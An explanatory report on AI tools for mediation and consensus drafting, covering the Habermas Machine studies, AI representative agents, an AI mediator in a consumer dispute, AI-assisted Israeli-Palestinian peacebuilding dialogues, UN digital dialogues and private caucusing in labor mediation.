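In one of their examples, three people gave their views on lowering speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and the other two thought the limits were mostly fine. The system wrote a statement saying that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near places like schools, and that drivers should learn how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included some of the first person's reasons but did not support lowering the limits.

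People preferred the system's best statement to the best-liked opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. This is a weak comparison, because nobody wrote those opinions to win agreement. The rounds in which members started on different sides, roughly half of the total, are more informative. In 41% of them, at least one of the system's statements got everyone to agree at least somewhat.

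The researchers also checked whether the system was just writing sensible paragraphs that anyone would like. For some statements, they left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. Those members agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the statements depended on whose opinions were included, though the effect was small.

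*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains why the 2024 system replaced scores with rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate their likes or dislikes. The paper also reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

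### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred, up to about half of their base pay. In every round, the other members compared one statement from their mediator with one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher.

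That margin is modest, since a randomly chosen member of the public with brief training still won more than 40% of the time. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human-written ones, and length influenced people's ratings. The advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also rated the statements. They found the AI statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They found no difference in whether a statement was a fair summary or included the minority's view. The paper's abstract describes the AI statements as more "unbiased", which fits these ratings only in the narrow sense that the raters thought the AI statements less likely to be the writer's own opinion.

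None of the human mediators was a professional, and they worked without the critique round. A professional mediator would spend most of her time asking people questions, but these mediators could only read short paragraphs and write one, so the experiment compared writing more than mediation. For writing, the machine's speed may matter more than its 56% result, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

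Participants in the deliberation procedure knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that this knowledge may have affected the ratings. People may trust a machine as objective without realizing that its designers chose the voting rule and tuned the models. The concern is plausible because reactive devaluation also depends on who people think wrote a text. Showing people the same statement, attributed either to a human or to a machine, would help separate the effect of the text from the effect of its source.

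### What the critiques added

The three main sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, went through the full procedure. When participants chose between the winning first statement and the winning revision, they preferred the revision 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in the three sets.

People might prefer a revision simply because they had just spent several minutes writing a critique and expected the new text to be better. Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 people, who all wrote critiques and then compared two kinds of new statement, one that the system wrote after seeing the critiques and one that it wrote without seeing them. Groups still ranked the statements written with the critiques higher, after adjustment for length.

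This is the best evidence in the study that the single-text cycle works when a machine writes the drafts. Everyone put in the same effort, so the improvement must come from what people wrote. The revisions also moved toward the minority's opinions, which suggests that the people least happy with the first draft had the most to correct. The experiments stopped after one critique, so they cannot show whether a fifth or tenth revision would still help.

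### Did the groups come closer together?

Before and after the discussions, people said how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues defined group agreement as the difference between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, a 4–1 split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100.

In the three main sets of groups, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one of the three sets, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of the question, whatever they thought of the group statement, rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

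A separate set of 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement did not change, so reading others' opinions was evidently not enough to increase it. But they did not talk to each other either, so the comparison does not show whether the Habermas Machine does better than five people talking in a room.

The effect does not seem unique to AI. An exploratory analysis found that opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds that the human mediators won. A text that tries to speak for everyone may bring people closer, whoever writes it. Participants said that their view had stayed the same after 60% of rounds and had moved toward the group's after 30%.

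The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The nonprofit Sortition Foundation recruited them to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Over three weekly sessions, participants discussed nine questions on topics including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. Endorsement was about as high as in the other groups, and group agreement again rose. Unlike most real citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts first.

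The study measured how people felt about positions and texts much more than how they felt about each other. A critique in Communications of the ACM points out that Tessler and colleagues did not test whether participants came to respect or trust those they disagreed with. Respect and trust hardly matter between strangers who meet online for an hour, but they may matter more than the wording for the two groups in the hospital dispute, who will still be neighbors after the board votes.

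### Newer systems

These results were published in 2024, but the participants took part in 2023 and the language model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022. Current models would very likely write better statements. How much better is unknown, because no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments with human participants, on either the original system or a newer model.

The Habermas Machine can only elect a statement that its language model has already written, and nothing in the writing step guarantees a fair one. A later paper, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), describes a way to apply the fairness rule during the writing. The program builds a statement one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and searches for the text with the highest score for the person it serves worst. This improved the worst-off person's score in tests,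 but the people were simulated.

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the writing to humans. The system contains voice interviews with 90 Americans. A user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The user can listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their views, revise the draft and see how the predictions change. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the clips wrote policies that acknowledged more viewpoints than those who saw only the predicted support. The predictions matched the interviewees' real positions on the two original proposals 82% of the time, but nobody asked the interviewees about the students' revised versions.

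### AI representatives

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write opinions, read drafts and write critiques. A more radical idea is to have an AI system do this for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) proposed that such a representative should lead the group to the same decision it would have reached if the person had taken part. They fine-tuned language models to stand in for people in consensus-finding and concluded that the approach was feasible.

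In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put the idea on a public website. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent then joins discussions, either when the user asks or on its own at regular intervals. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner and recalculates it whenever something changes. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

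The agents sounded too much alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Longer notes on the user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive, so the language model may have been substituting its own view for the user's.

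Users could correct all of this but rarely did. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site, only eight revised an opinion, despite weekly emails inviting them to check. It seems more likely that many of the other 83 never looked than that they were all satisfied. Criticism can hardly improve a draft if the people it is supposed to represent do not read it.

Low and colleagues also used ten of the discussions to compare ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the statements for representativeness and actionability. Representativeness is how often a judge rated a statement as fitting a participant better than a plain one-step summary did. Actionability, scored from 1 to 5, is how close the statement came to a usable policy.

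| Method | Representativeness, OpenAI judge | Representativeness, Anthropic judge | Actionability, OpenAI judge | Actionability, Anthropic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes, with an instruction to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

They conclude that making a statement more actionable tends to make it less representative, since naming an actor or a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. That is plausible, but the conclusion depends heavily on the OpenAI judge's scores. The Anthropic judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as the less specific one and nearly twice as actionable, so being specific might reduce representativeness only slightly. Asking the users themselves would be a better test than adding a third AI judge.

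Other studies also find that groups of AI agents are a poor substitute for groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each person's initial answer to an AI agent. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by roughly 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairest comparisons. About a fifth of the humans had never posted a message, while the agents almost always joined in. A logic puzzle has a right answer, so the gap might be different for moral questions.

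In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) studied 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. The questions had no right answer, and their topics came from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and as careful to give reasons. But they started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and telling them to play different characters did not make them deliberate like humans.

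*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Agents modeled on Swiss lawmakers wrote short joint statements for their parties on twelve proposals put to a popular vote. These statements generally covered more of the different views within a party than the party's own press release did. However, those views came from the simulated lawmakers, and a press release is written to present a single party line rather than the range of views within the party.

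### A mediator for a consumer dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested an AI mediator in a dispute where the two sides can trade concessions. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and who, if anyone, apologizes.

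Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people to play the seller in a dispute over text chat, with a language model, GPT-4o, as the buyer. In 55 disputes, an AI mediator based on GPT-5 could step in after any message. In 50, a person recruited online could do so, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were novices and worked from nearly the same instructions as the AI.

Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most. The buyer's points were fixed: 57 for a refund, 16 for removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own review and 13 for an apology. Hale and Gratch measured the room for trades, which they call integrative potential, from the two lists of points:

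$$IP = 1 - \frac{b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + b_3 s_3 + b_4 s_4}{\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + b_3^2 + b_4^2}\;\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2}}$$

Here $b_k$ and $s_k$ are the points that the buyer and the seller gave to issue $k$. The fraction is close to 1 when both sides divide their points among the issues in similar proportions. If a seller puts 60 points on avoiding a refund, 20 on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues, the potential is only 0.01, because both sides mainly want to win on the refund. If the seller instead puts 60 on the review and 20 on the refund, the potential rises to 0.44. The seller can then pay the refund in return for removal of the review, and each side gets what it values most.

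The AI mediator calmed the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the anger, fear and sadness in their messages fell from 0.24 just before it stepped in to 0.18 just after. These emotions did not drop significantly with human mediators, or at the points in the unmediated chats where the AI would have stepped in. A language model scored the messages. Its anger scores matched human ratings moderately well (a correlation of 0.58), but its fear scores did not match them at all.

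The evidence on joint gains, the points both sides earned together, is weaker. The AI did better relative to the human mediators as the room for trades grew, but the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was significant for the seller's points alone but not for the buyer's.

The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in what they wrote. The AI proposed a trade-off in 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. In one message, it suggested that the buyer post a brief apology while the seller removed the review and gave a 20% store credit. A human mediator offered less help, telling the parties that both would "have to make some compromises". All the mediators could see how each side had divided its points. Real mediators seldom have this information, so the AI's advantage might shrink if it first had to find out what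 people wanted.

With an AI mediator, 47% of disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, so the experiment does not yet show that an AI mediator gets more disputes settled. When two people play out the same dispute, only about one in five ends with someone walking away, so the AI that played the buyer may have been harder to deal with than a person.

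### When values cannot be traded

The jersey dispute rests on the assumption that people will give up any one thing for enough of something else. Given the same 100 points, a resident who believes that abortion kills a person might put all of them on whether the hospital performs abortions, and a resident on the other side might do the same. Their lists would then be identical, the integrative potential would be zero, and even a mediator who is good at finding trades would find none.

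An AI mediator that suggests trade-offs at every third opening might provoke the anger that Ginges and colleagues found when they offered moral absolutists money. Suggesting apologies is more promising, because symbolic concessions reduced anger in the same research. But an apology offered together with store credit may look like part of a trade. Nobody seems to have tested an AI mediator on people who hold a sacred value, so both points are guesses from related evidence.

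The calming effect might also occur in moral disputes, since angry people stop listening in those as well as in commercial ones. But the AI's messages typically did three things at once, such as showing that it had listened, asking a question and offering a deal, so Hale and Gratch cannot say which of these calmed the sellers. If it was the offer of a deal, the mediator would have less to say in a dispute where no deal is possible.

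The Habermas Machine depends less on trades, since it looks for sentences that people can already endorse. Its problem is that people can endorse a shared statement without conceding anything. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) separates consensus, which is what different people can agree on, from compromise, which requires each side to give something up. In that study, a language model wrote compromises between opposing views, and human evaluators preferred the versions it wrote with guidance on empathy and neutrality. However, the evaluators were judging whether a compromise was acceptable, which is much easier than making the concession themselves.

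The statements produced in the Habermas Machine experiments were not binding on anyone. The researchers had also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the hardest moral disputes may be missing. In the virtual assembly, opinions did not move at all on Brexit, one of the most entrenched issues.

Such a system could still be useful to the hospital board. It could produce dozens of versions of a policy that excuses objecting staff and sends patients to an outside clinic, and the private critiques would show which phrases each group refuses to sign. A revision may resolve an objection to the word "care" or "patient". But if a group objects to the clinic itself, the next sixteen drafts will fail for the same reason, even though the election will still produce a winner.

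## What happened when AI drafting was tried in a live conflict?

The Habermas Machine's participants were strangers in Britain with little at stake, and a method that works for them could fail among people at war. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues tried AI-assisted drafting with Israelis and Palestinians. They think it may be the first use of language models to bridge divides in such a conflict (*Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground*, 2025).

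The participants were peacebuilders who already worked for organizations that try to bring the two sides together. They came through the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 such groups. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose software ran the dialogues, and a co-author works for ALLMEP, so the people who wrote this account have a stake in the project's success.

### Three separate dialogues, then a joint one

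The attack of October 7, 2023 and the war that followed had damaged trust even among peacebuilders. Before the joint dialogue, the organizers therefore held separate ones with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Palestinian citizens of Israel had their own dialogue because they may not fully identify with either of the other groups.

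The organizers asked Israeli Jews to answer first because they belonged to the more powerful side. The first group would have to answer without reassuring results from the others. Going first at Camp David had let Israel suggest changes early, but in 2024 it meant committing before the other groups did.

Each group listed its "red lines", both what its members would not do and what they would not accept from the other side. The organizers then looked for matches between groups. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had independently ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Other matches were looser. The same Palestinians objected to anyone who supported the Israeli army and considered it moral. The nearest Israeli red line was against harming Palestinian civilians, which an Israeli could easily respect while still admiring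 the army.

One of the Israeli red lines was justifying the October 7 attack. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organizers reviewed this red line, some worried that it would also stop people from discussing why the attack happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analyzing its causes. Only justifying it would be off limits. This distinction may have been the most useful piece of drafting in the project, and the organizers reached it by talking to each other, without a language model.

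### From answers to statements

Each dialogue followed the same steps:

1. Participants anonymously answer open questions in their own words and vote on some of each other's answers. Software predicts how they would have voted on the rest.
2. The team selects "bridging statements", the answers most likely to have support on every side.
3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series lists the distinct ideas in these answers. It then writes a short statement for each idea, keeping the participants' words and phrases where possible.
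4. Native speakers compare the statements with the original answers, and the team revises them until a group with members from every side considers them fair.
5. Participants vote on the final statements, and the team counts the votes without any AI predictions or summaries.

People from each side also reviewed the questions before participants saw them, and the results after the vote. Konya and colleagues assumed the AI would make mistakes, so they relied on these reviews and on the final vote to catch them.

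To select bridging statements, the team used max-min agreement, the lowest approval rate in any group:

$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G}\, a(s, G)$$

Here $a(s, G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$. Suppose the three groups have 50, 14 and 7 members and vote on two statements:

| Statement | Israeli Jews | Palestinians, West Bank and Gaza | Palestinian citizens of Israel | Everyone | Max-min agreement |
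|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 48 of 50 (96%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 83% | 50% |
| Y | 40 of 50 (80%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 82% | 80% |

X narrowly wins a simple count because the largest group strongly supports it, but Y easily wins on max-min agreement. The organizers expected unequal turnout and did not want to turn anyone away, so they needed a measure that a large group could not dominate.

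The measure has a weakness when the team also divides people by age, gender and religiosity. With many small groups, one wrong prediction about one of them can sink a good statement. The team therefore added statements that did well under a second method, which the social media platform X uses to choose the Community Notes it attaches to posts. It models each vote, counted as 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, as

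$$v(s,p) \approx \mu + i_p + i_s + f_p f_s$$

The term $\mu$ is the general tendency to agree, $i_p$ is how readily person $p$ agrees with anything, and $i_s$ is the broad appeal of statement $s$. The numbers $f_p$ and $f_s$ place the person and the statement along the main line of division. Suppose one person has $f_p = 1$ and another has $f_p = -1$. A statement with $f_s = 0.5$ then has a slant that raises the first person's predicted vote by 0.5 and lowers the second's by 0.5. The program estimates all these numbers from the votes, without data on who is Israeli or Palestinian. A good bridging statement has a high $i_s$ and an $f_s$ near zero.

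To decide which language to use for the model's instructions, the team also produced several sets of statements, some with instructions and examples in English and others with them in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. Native speakers picked the set that best reflected the original answers, without knowing how the model had produced each one. They always preferred the set made with instructions and examples in their own language. These were small, quick tests, but they suggest that a model instructed in English may reflect people's answers less well, even when its translations are correct.

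In the joint dialogue, participants wrote in Hebrew, Arabic or English, and Google Translate translated every answer into the other two languages within moments. Nobody could check those translations before people voted on them. Native speakers checked the final statements, but small differences remained. The English and Arabic versions of one statement were appeals for people to "demand" an end to occupation, but the verb in the Hebrew version means "call for".

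A mediator using Fisher's single-text method can propose something that neither side has suggested, but the peacebuilders' language model only condensed answers that were already popular on every side. A package in which each side accepts something it dislikes would rarely pass the second step, because its separate parts would score badly. Konya and colleagues suggest that a future system could propose such packages and revise them after criticism, as the Habermas Machine does, before the same final vote.

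### Ten statements

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Statement | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 93% |
| An international fund to lay the foundations for a solution | 93% |
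| A place for civil society in peace talks | 94% |
| A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 90% |
| **To people in the region** | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 92% |
| Press governments to stop fighting and negotiate | 84% |
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

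Participants also ranked the statements. First place earned one point, second place half a point, third place a third of a point, and so on. The team then averaged the scores of the three groups. The peacebuilders agreed with all five demands but ranked the ceasefire and hostage demand far above the others. It scored 0.88 out of a possible 1, and no other demand scored above 0.33.

These numbers are impressive for the middle of a war, but they come from few people. About 138 people took part in the joint dialogue, and only 71 voted on all ten statements: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and seven Palestinian citizens of Israel. One dissenter among the seven would lower that group's approval to 86%, so all seven must have supported each of the nine statements that scored 90% or more. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only two-thirds of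 a larger population agreed with a statement, all seven people in a random sample would still agree about 6% of the time.

The two published versions of the study also differ on which statement scored 84%. In the final version it is the one about pressing governments, while in the preprint by Konya and colleagues it is the one about ending occupation. The two statements' ranking scores are also swapped, so one version probably has a mistake in the table. The difference matters because ending occupation would require much more of Israelis than negotiations would. Neither version gives results for each group. But 42 votes out of 50 is exactly 84%, and no whole number of votes out of seven or 14 rounds to that figure, so the reluctant group was most likely the Israeli Jews.

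### What the numbers leave out

Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research. They had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether skilled human facilitators would have found the same ten statements, or better ones. They estimate that the language model did in hours what can take months of negotiation over wording, which seems plausible, but they did not measure it.

They also chose not to publish results that somebody could use to stir up division, or statements about the peacebuilders' internal strategy. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) reports some of the disagreements. Jewish Israelis put more emphasis on building relationships and addressing trauma, and Palestinians on justice, self-determination and ending occupation. Participants also split 53% to 42% over whether to put pressure on leaders first or build public support first. ALLMEP describes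 agreement across the groups as generally above 60%, so the ten published statements were among the most popular.

The results also don't represent the views of the two publics, because everyone involved had chosen peacebuilding as a job or a cause. In July 2026, only 29% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority, according to Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026). Choosing moderates makes an agreement easier to reach and leaves out the people most likely to reject it.

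Konya and colleagues also warn that a system that rewards only agreement will tend to select vague statements. "Recognize both sides' trauma" does not commit a government to any specific action. The ceasefire demand is much more concrete, but it leaves out the terms negotiators were arguing about, such as the order of the releases and who would govern Gaza afterward.

Most participants who gave feedback liked the process, and some said anonymity let them speak without fear of being judged. Others felt the live sessions left too little time to think, or wanted to see each other's faces. A caucus with a human mediator would give participants more time, but it would not be anonymous.

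### What became of the joint letter

The team turned the five demands into a letter from "a united body of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders". In October 2024 ALLMEP promised to deliver the demands to the international community. ALLMEP later reported, in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025), that the project's findings had informed advocacy in the United States and Europe. No government appears to have answered the letter publicly.

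Some of what the letter asked for has happened. ALLMEP's *The People's Peace Summit* (2026) lists fragile ceasefires and a role for civil society in the New York Declaration, a diplomatic plan that 142 countries supported. In June 2026 ALLMEP announced the launch of an international fund for peacebuilding. But ALLMEP does not credit the letter with any of this, and it had campaigned for such a fund long before the AI project. In June 2024, before the project had finished, the G7 countries promised to work more closely with civil society. Prospect reported that some 160 peacebuilding organizations had already lobbied them on the subject in a different letter.

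ALLMEP calls the fund its core demand, and the participants came from ALLMEP's member organizations. The organizers also chose the topics of the published statements partly by asking what ALLMEP could act on. Strong support for the fund may therefore reflect the network's agreement with its own program more than anything new that AI uncovered.

The method was used again after the letter. In June 2025, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in another dialogue and a follow-up poll, according to ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*. The dialogue came just before a meeting in Paris where civil society representatives signed a joint call for a two-state solution. ALLMEP says many of the Paris recommendations went into the New York Declaration. This is a more plausible route from an AI-assisted dialogue to a diplomatic text, but any influence would have been indirect, through the Paris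 meeting, and it is unclear how much the dialogue contributed.

### The United Nations' digital dialogues

The United Nations had used the same software in conflicts since 2020, mainly to inform its mediators. In a "digital dialogue", a UN official asks up to 1,000 people questions at once, and they answer and vote in their own languages and dialects. The UN has adapted the platform for more than 20 settings, including Libya, Yemen, Afghanistan and Guatemala, according to CMI (2026), a Finnish peacemaking organization. The software sorts the answers and estimates how much support each has in different parts of the population, but it does not write the agreement.

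In Libya, the UN envoy Stephanie Williams used these dialogues during the ceasefire negotiations. In Yemen, the office of the UN envoy held a series of them. According to an award entry published by IRCAI, an AI research center, the dialogues in both countries were about the opportunities and challenges of the peace process. A mediator could use the answers to judge which concessions the public might tolerate, and could cite them when a delegation claimed to speak for everyone. But the mediator decided what to do with the answers and the parties decided what to sign, so it is hard to trace any clause in a Libyan or Yemeni text back to a dialogue.

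A separate consultation in Yemen came closer to single-text drafting because it began with a text. CMI had helped Yemen's main political parties write a joint vision of the country in 2040 as a federal democracy. Kufus (2026), an adviser to CMI, recounts in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* that few young people had been involved. Between January and March 2025, a WhatsApp chatbot showed the text to 150 young party members whom the parties had nominated. It asked them ten open questions, including what was missing and what would stand in the way. About 60% of the answers were voice messages, which helped people who found writing difficult. AI programs transcribed and translated the answers and grouped them by theme.

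About 77% of the participants liked the vision overall, though many wanted to know how anyone would carry it out. They split almost evenly on whether national reconciliation was still possible, whether foreign involvement helped, and whether democracy or stability should come first. CMI gave the parties the results to use in planning the next steps. For someone revising the text, these three splits are more useful than the 77%, because they show where people will object to a sentence that sounds agreeable.

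The AI also sometimes confused "federalism" with "decentralization", and staff had to correct it. The words are close in meaning, but Yemen's national dialogue of 2013–2014 collapsed partly over federalism. If a draft uses the two words interchangeably, one side could read it as a promise of regional self-government and another as a promise of better local offices.

The UN continues to promote these tools. In May 2026 its staff presented Remesh to trainees from Central Asia and Afghanistan, according to the UN's center for preventive diplomacy in the region (UNRCCA, 2026). Labor relations seem to be behind diplomacy here, since no union and employer appear to have published a trial of a shared AI drafter.

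### A drafting tool for one side

A party can also use AI to improve a text in its own favor. Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, said at a Moscow conference on 27 November 2026 that he used AI to analyze drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал reported that he called it an effective way to formulate diplomatic and legal arguments for Moscow (*Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения*, 2026). The news agency УНН noted that he did not name the model (*Представитель путина заявил, что обсуждает детали мирного соглашения с Украиной*, 2026).

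There is nothing improper in this. Every delegation brings lawyers who look for wording that favors their own side, and Ukraine's negotiators could use AI in the same way. But a party's tool has a different goal from a shared one. The shared tool in the peacebuilders' project looked for high max-min agreement. A party's tool looks for the text that is best for its owner among those the other side would still sign:

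$$\text{shared: } \max_s \min_G a(s,G) \qquad\quad \text{one side's: } \max_s V_{\text{own}}(s) \ \text{ subject to } \ V_{\text{other}}(s) \ge 0$$

Here $V$ is a text's value to one side, which is zero if the sides reach no agreement. In the wage dispute, where the bargaining zone runs from 3.0% to 3.4%, the employer's tool would aim for 3.0% and the union's for 3.4%. A shared tool would have no reason to favor either end.

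The same applies to small changes in wording, like moving the word "full" in the Camp David text on Sinai. A language model can produce hundreds of such changes in minutes and pick those that give the side using it the most leeway while looking routine to the other side. The other side would then be wise to check every draft with its own tool. If both sides do this, they are back to trading competing drafts, which single-text drafting was meant to avoid.

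The same commercial model could do either job, so whether a drafter is shared depends on who controls it. In the peacebuilders' project, people from each side reviewed the questions, the wording and the results, and participants could vote a statement down. Only Russia decides what Dmitriev's AI is asked to do. He also told journalists that Russian models could help draft diplomatic agreements, according to Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026). Ukraine can read a draft from Russia as Russia's proposal, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But if a Russian model wrote the common text for both countries, Ukraine would have to trust training and instructions that it had no part in choosing.

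## What is gained and lost when a mediator meets each side in private?

An American labor mediator often begins a contract dispute by bringing the union and the employer together, mainly to establish which issues they disagree on. She then puts them in separate rooms and goes back and forth between them. Kolb (1977) interviewed ten labor mediators and watched two mediations for *The Mediator's Taxonomy of People in Mediation*. In the private meetings, called caucuses, the mediator tries to learn what each side would settle for. Asking directly is bad form, so she asks about other things and infers the answer by elimination.

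### A night of caucuses

In a composite example of a night of caucuses, drawn from Kolb's cases, the union wants two raises of 50 cents each, and management offers two of 35. In the management room, the mediator asks which parts of the offer matter most. Management then adds ten cents in the eighteenth month. An experienced union negotiator would take this as a hint that the ten cents could come sooner, but one mediator told Kolb that most bargaining committees miss such signals. The mediator can explain the hint in the union's room without management having promised anything.

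A mediator may also take one side's spokesman aside to talk "off the record", so that whatever he says is confidential and commits nobody. This works only if his committee allows it. In one of Kolb's cases, the mediator asked a teachers' union whether it would take a smaller raise, or the same raise later. The union president replied with a comparison to firefighters' pay and said the union could not change its initial position. An experienced representative from the state union sat silent because he had no authority to go off the record.

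The mediators worried most about people they called "goldbrick salesmen", who say they have reached their limit when they have not. A mediator who believes one will repeat the bluff to the other side with her own credibility behind it. Her main protection is local knowledge. The negotiators in an area tend to know one another, so she has often worked with the spokesman before or can ask a colleague about him. She also knows what similar employers have recently agreed to pay.

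In later fieldwork, Kolb compared mediators at a state agency with those at a field office of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the US agency that mediates labor disputes. The state mediators were "dealmakers", who built a package themselves and persuaded each side to take it. The federal mediators were "orchestrators", who arranged meetings so that the parties could do their own bargaining. Both types meet each side in private, but a dealmaker depends more on what she learns there because she has to write the deal.

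### The federal service after the cuts

FMCS had about 300 mediators when Kolb began. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to cut the whole agency from about 220 employees to a dozen, according to Federal News Network's *Federal labor mediation agency cuts staff down to ‘skeleton crew’* (2025). Six mediators remained, and the agency stopped helping bargaining units with fewer than 250 workers in health care or fewer than 1,000 in most other industries.

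Two federal courts reversed the cuts, according to the law firm Proskauer's *SDNY Judge Says No to FMCS Mediation Cuts*. In November 2025 a court in Rhode Island blocked the executive order that led to them. On 30 December a judge in New York struck down the size limits, which the agency had never explained, and ordered the agency to undo the layoffs.

The agency has recovered only in part. Its mediators handled 2,318 bargaining cases in fiscal 2024 and 684 in fiscal 2025, and it expected 2,072 in fiscal 2026, according to FMCS's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (2026). The same document budgets for 63 full-time mediation positions in 2026, down from 147 in 2025, and includes the president's request to close the agency in 2027. The agency still mediated 2,501 bargaining sessions between October 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to its *Fast Facts* (2026).

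Wagner (2026), in *Trump could get power to remove arbitrators handling federal worker grievances*, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) wants to let the president remove arbitrators from its roster. Arbitrators are not mediators, but a federal workers' union might still hesitate to confide in the agency if the president, who is in effect the employer, had this power.

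A small union that could not get a mediator in 2025 would be an obvious candidate for AI mediation. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) has not proposed offering it. The agency is evaluating AI tools for its own workflow and efficiency, according to its *President's Management Agenda FAQs* (2026).

### Why tell a mediator anything?

In the earlier wage dispute, the union will accept as little as 3.0% and the employer will pay up to 3.4%. If either side announces its limit, the other will insist on exactly that figure, so both keep quiet and may end up with a strike that neither wants. Brown and Ayres (1994) argued in *Economic Rationales for Mediation* that a mediator can learn both limits in private and reveal only that a deal exists. Each side then knows that a strike would be a waste, but still doesn't know how far the other would go.

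A mediator can also keep a failed offer from weakening the side that made it. If the union says across the table that it would take 3.2%, and the employer refuses, then 3.2% becomes the point from which the employer bargains down. Ayres and Nalebuff (1997), in *Common Knowledge as a Barrier to Negotiation*, explained that a mediator can keep an offer from becoming common knowledge, meaning something both sides know, know that the other knows, and so on. For instance, she can ask each side privately whether it would accept 3.2% if the other did, and announce a deal only if both say yes. If only the union says yes, it can work out that the employer refused, but the employer doesn't learn that the union was willing.

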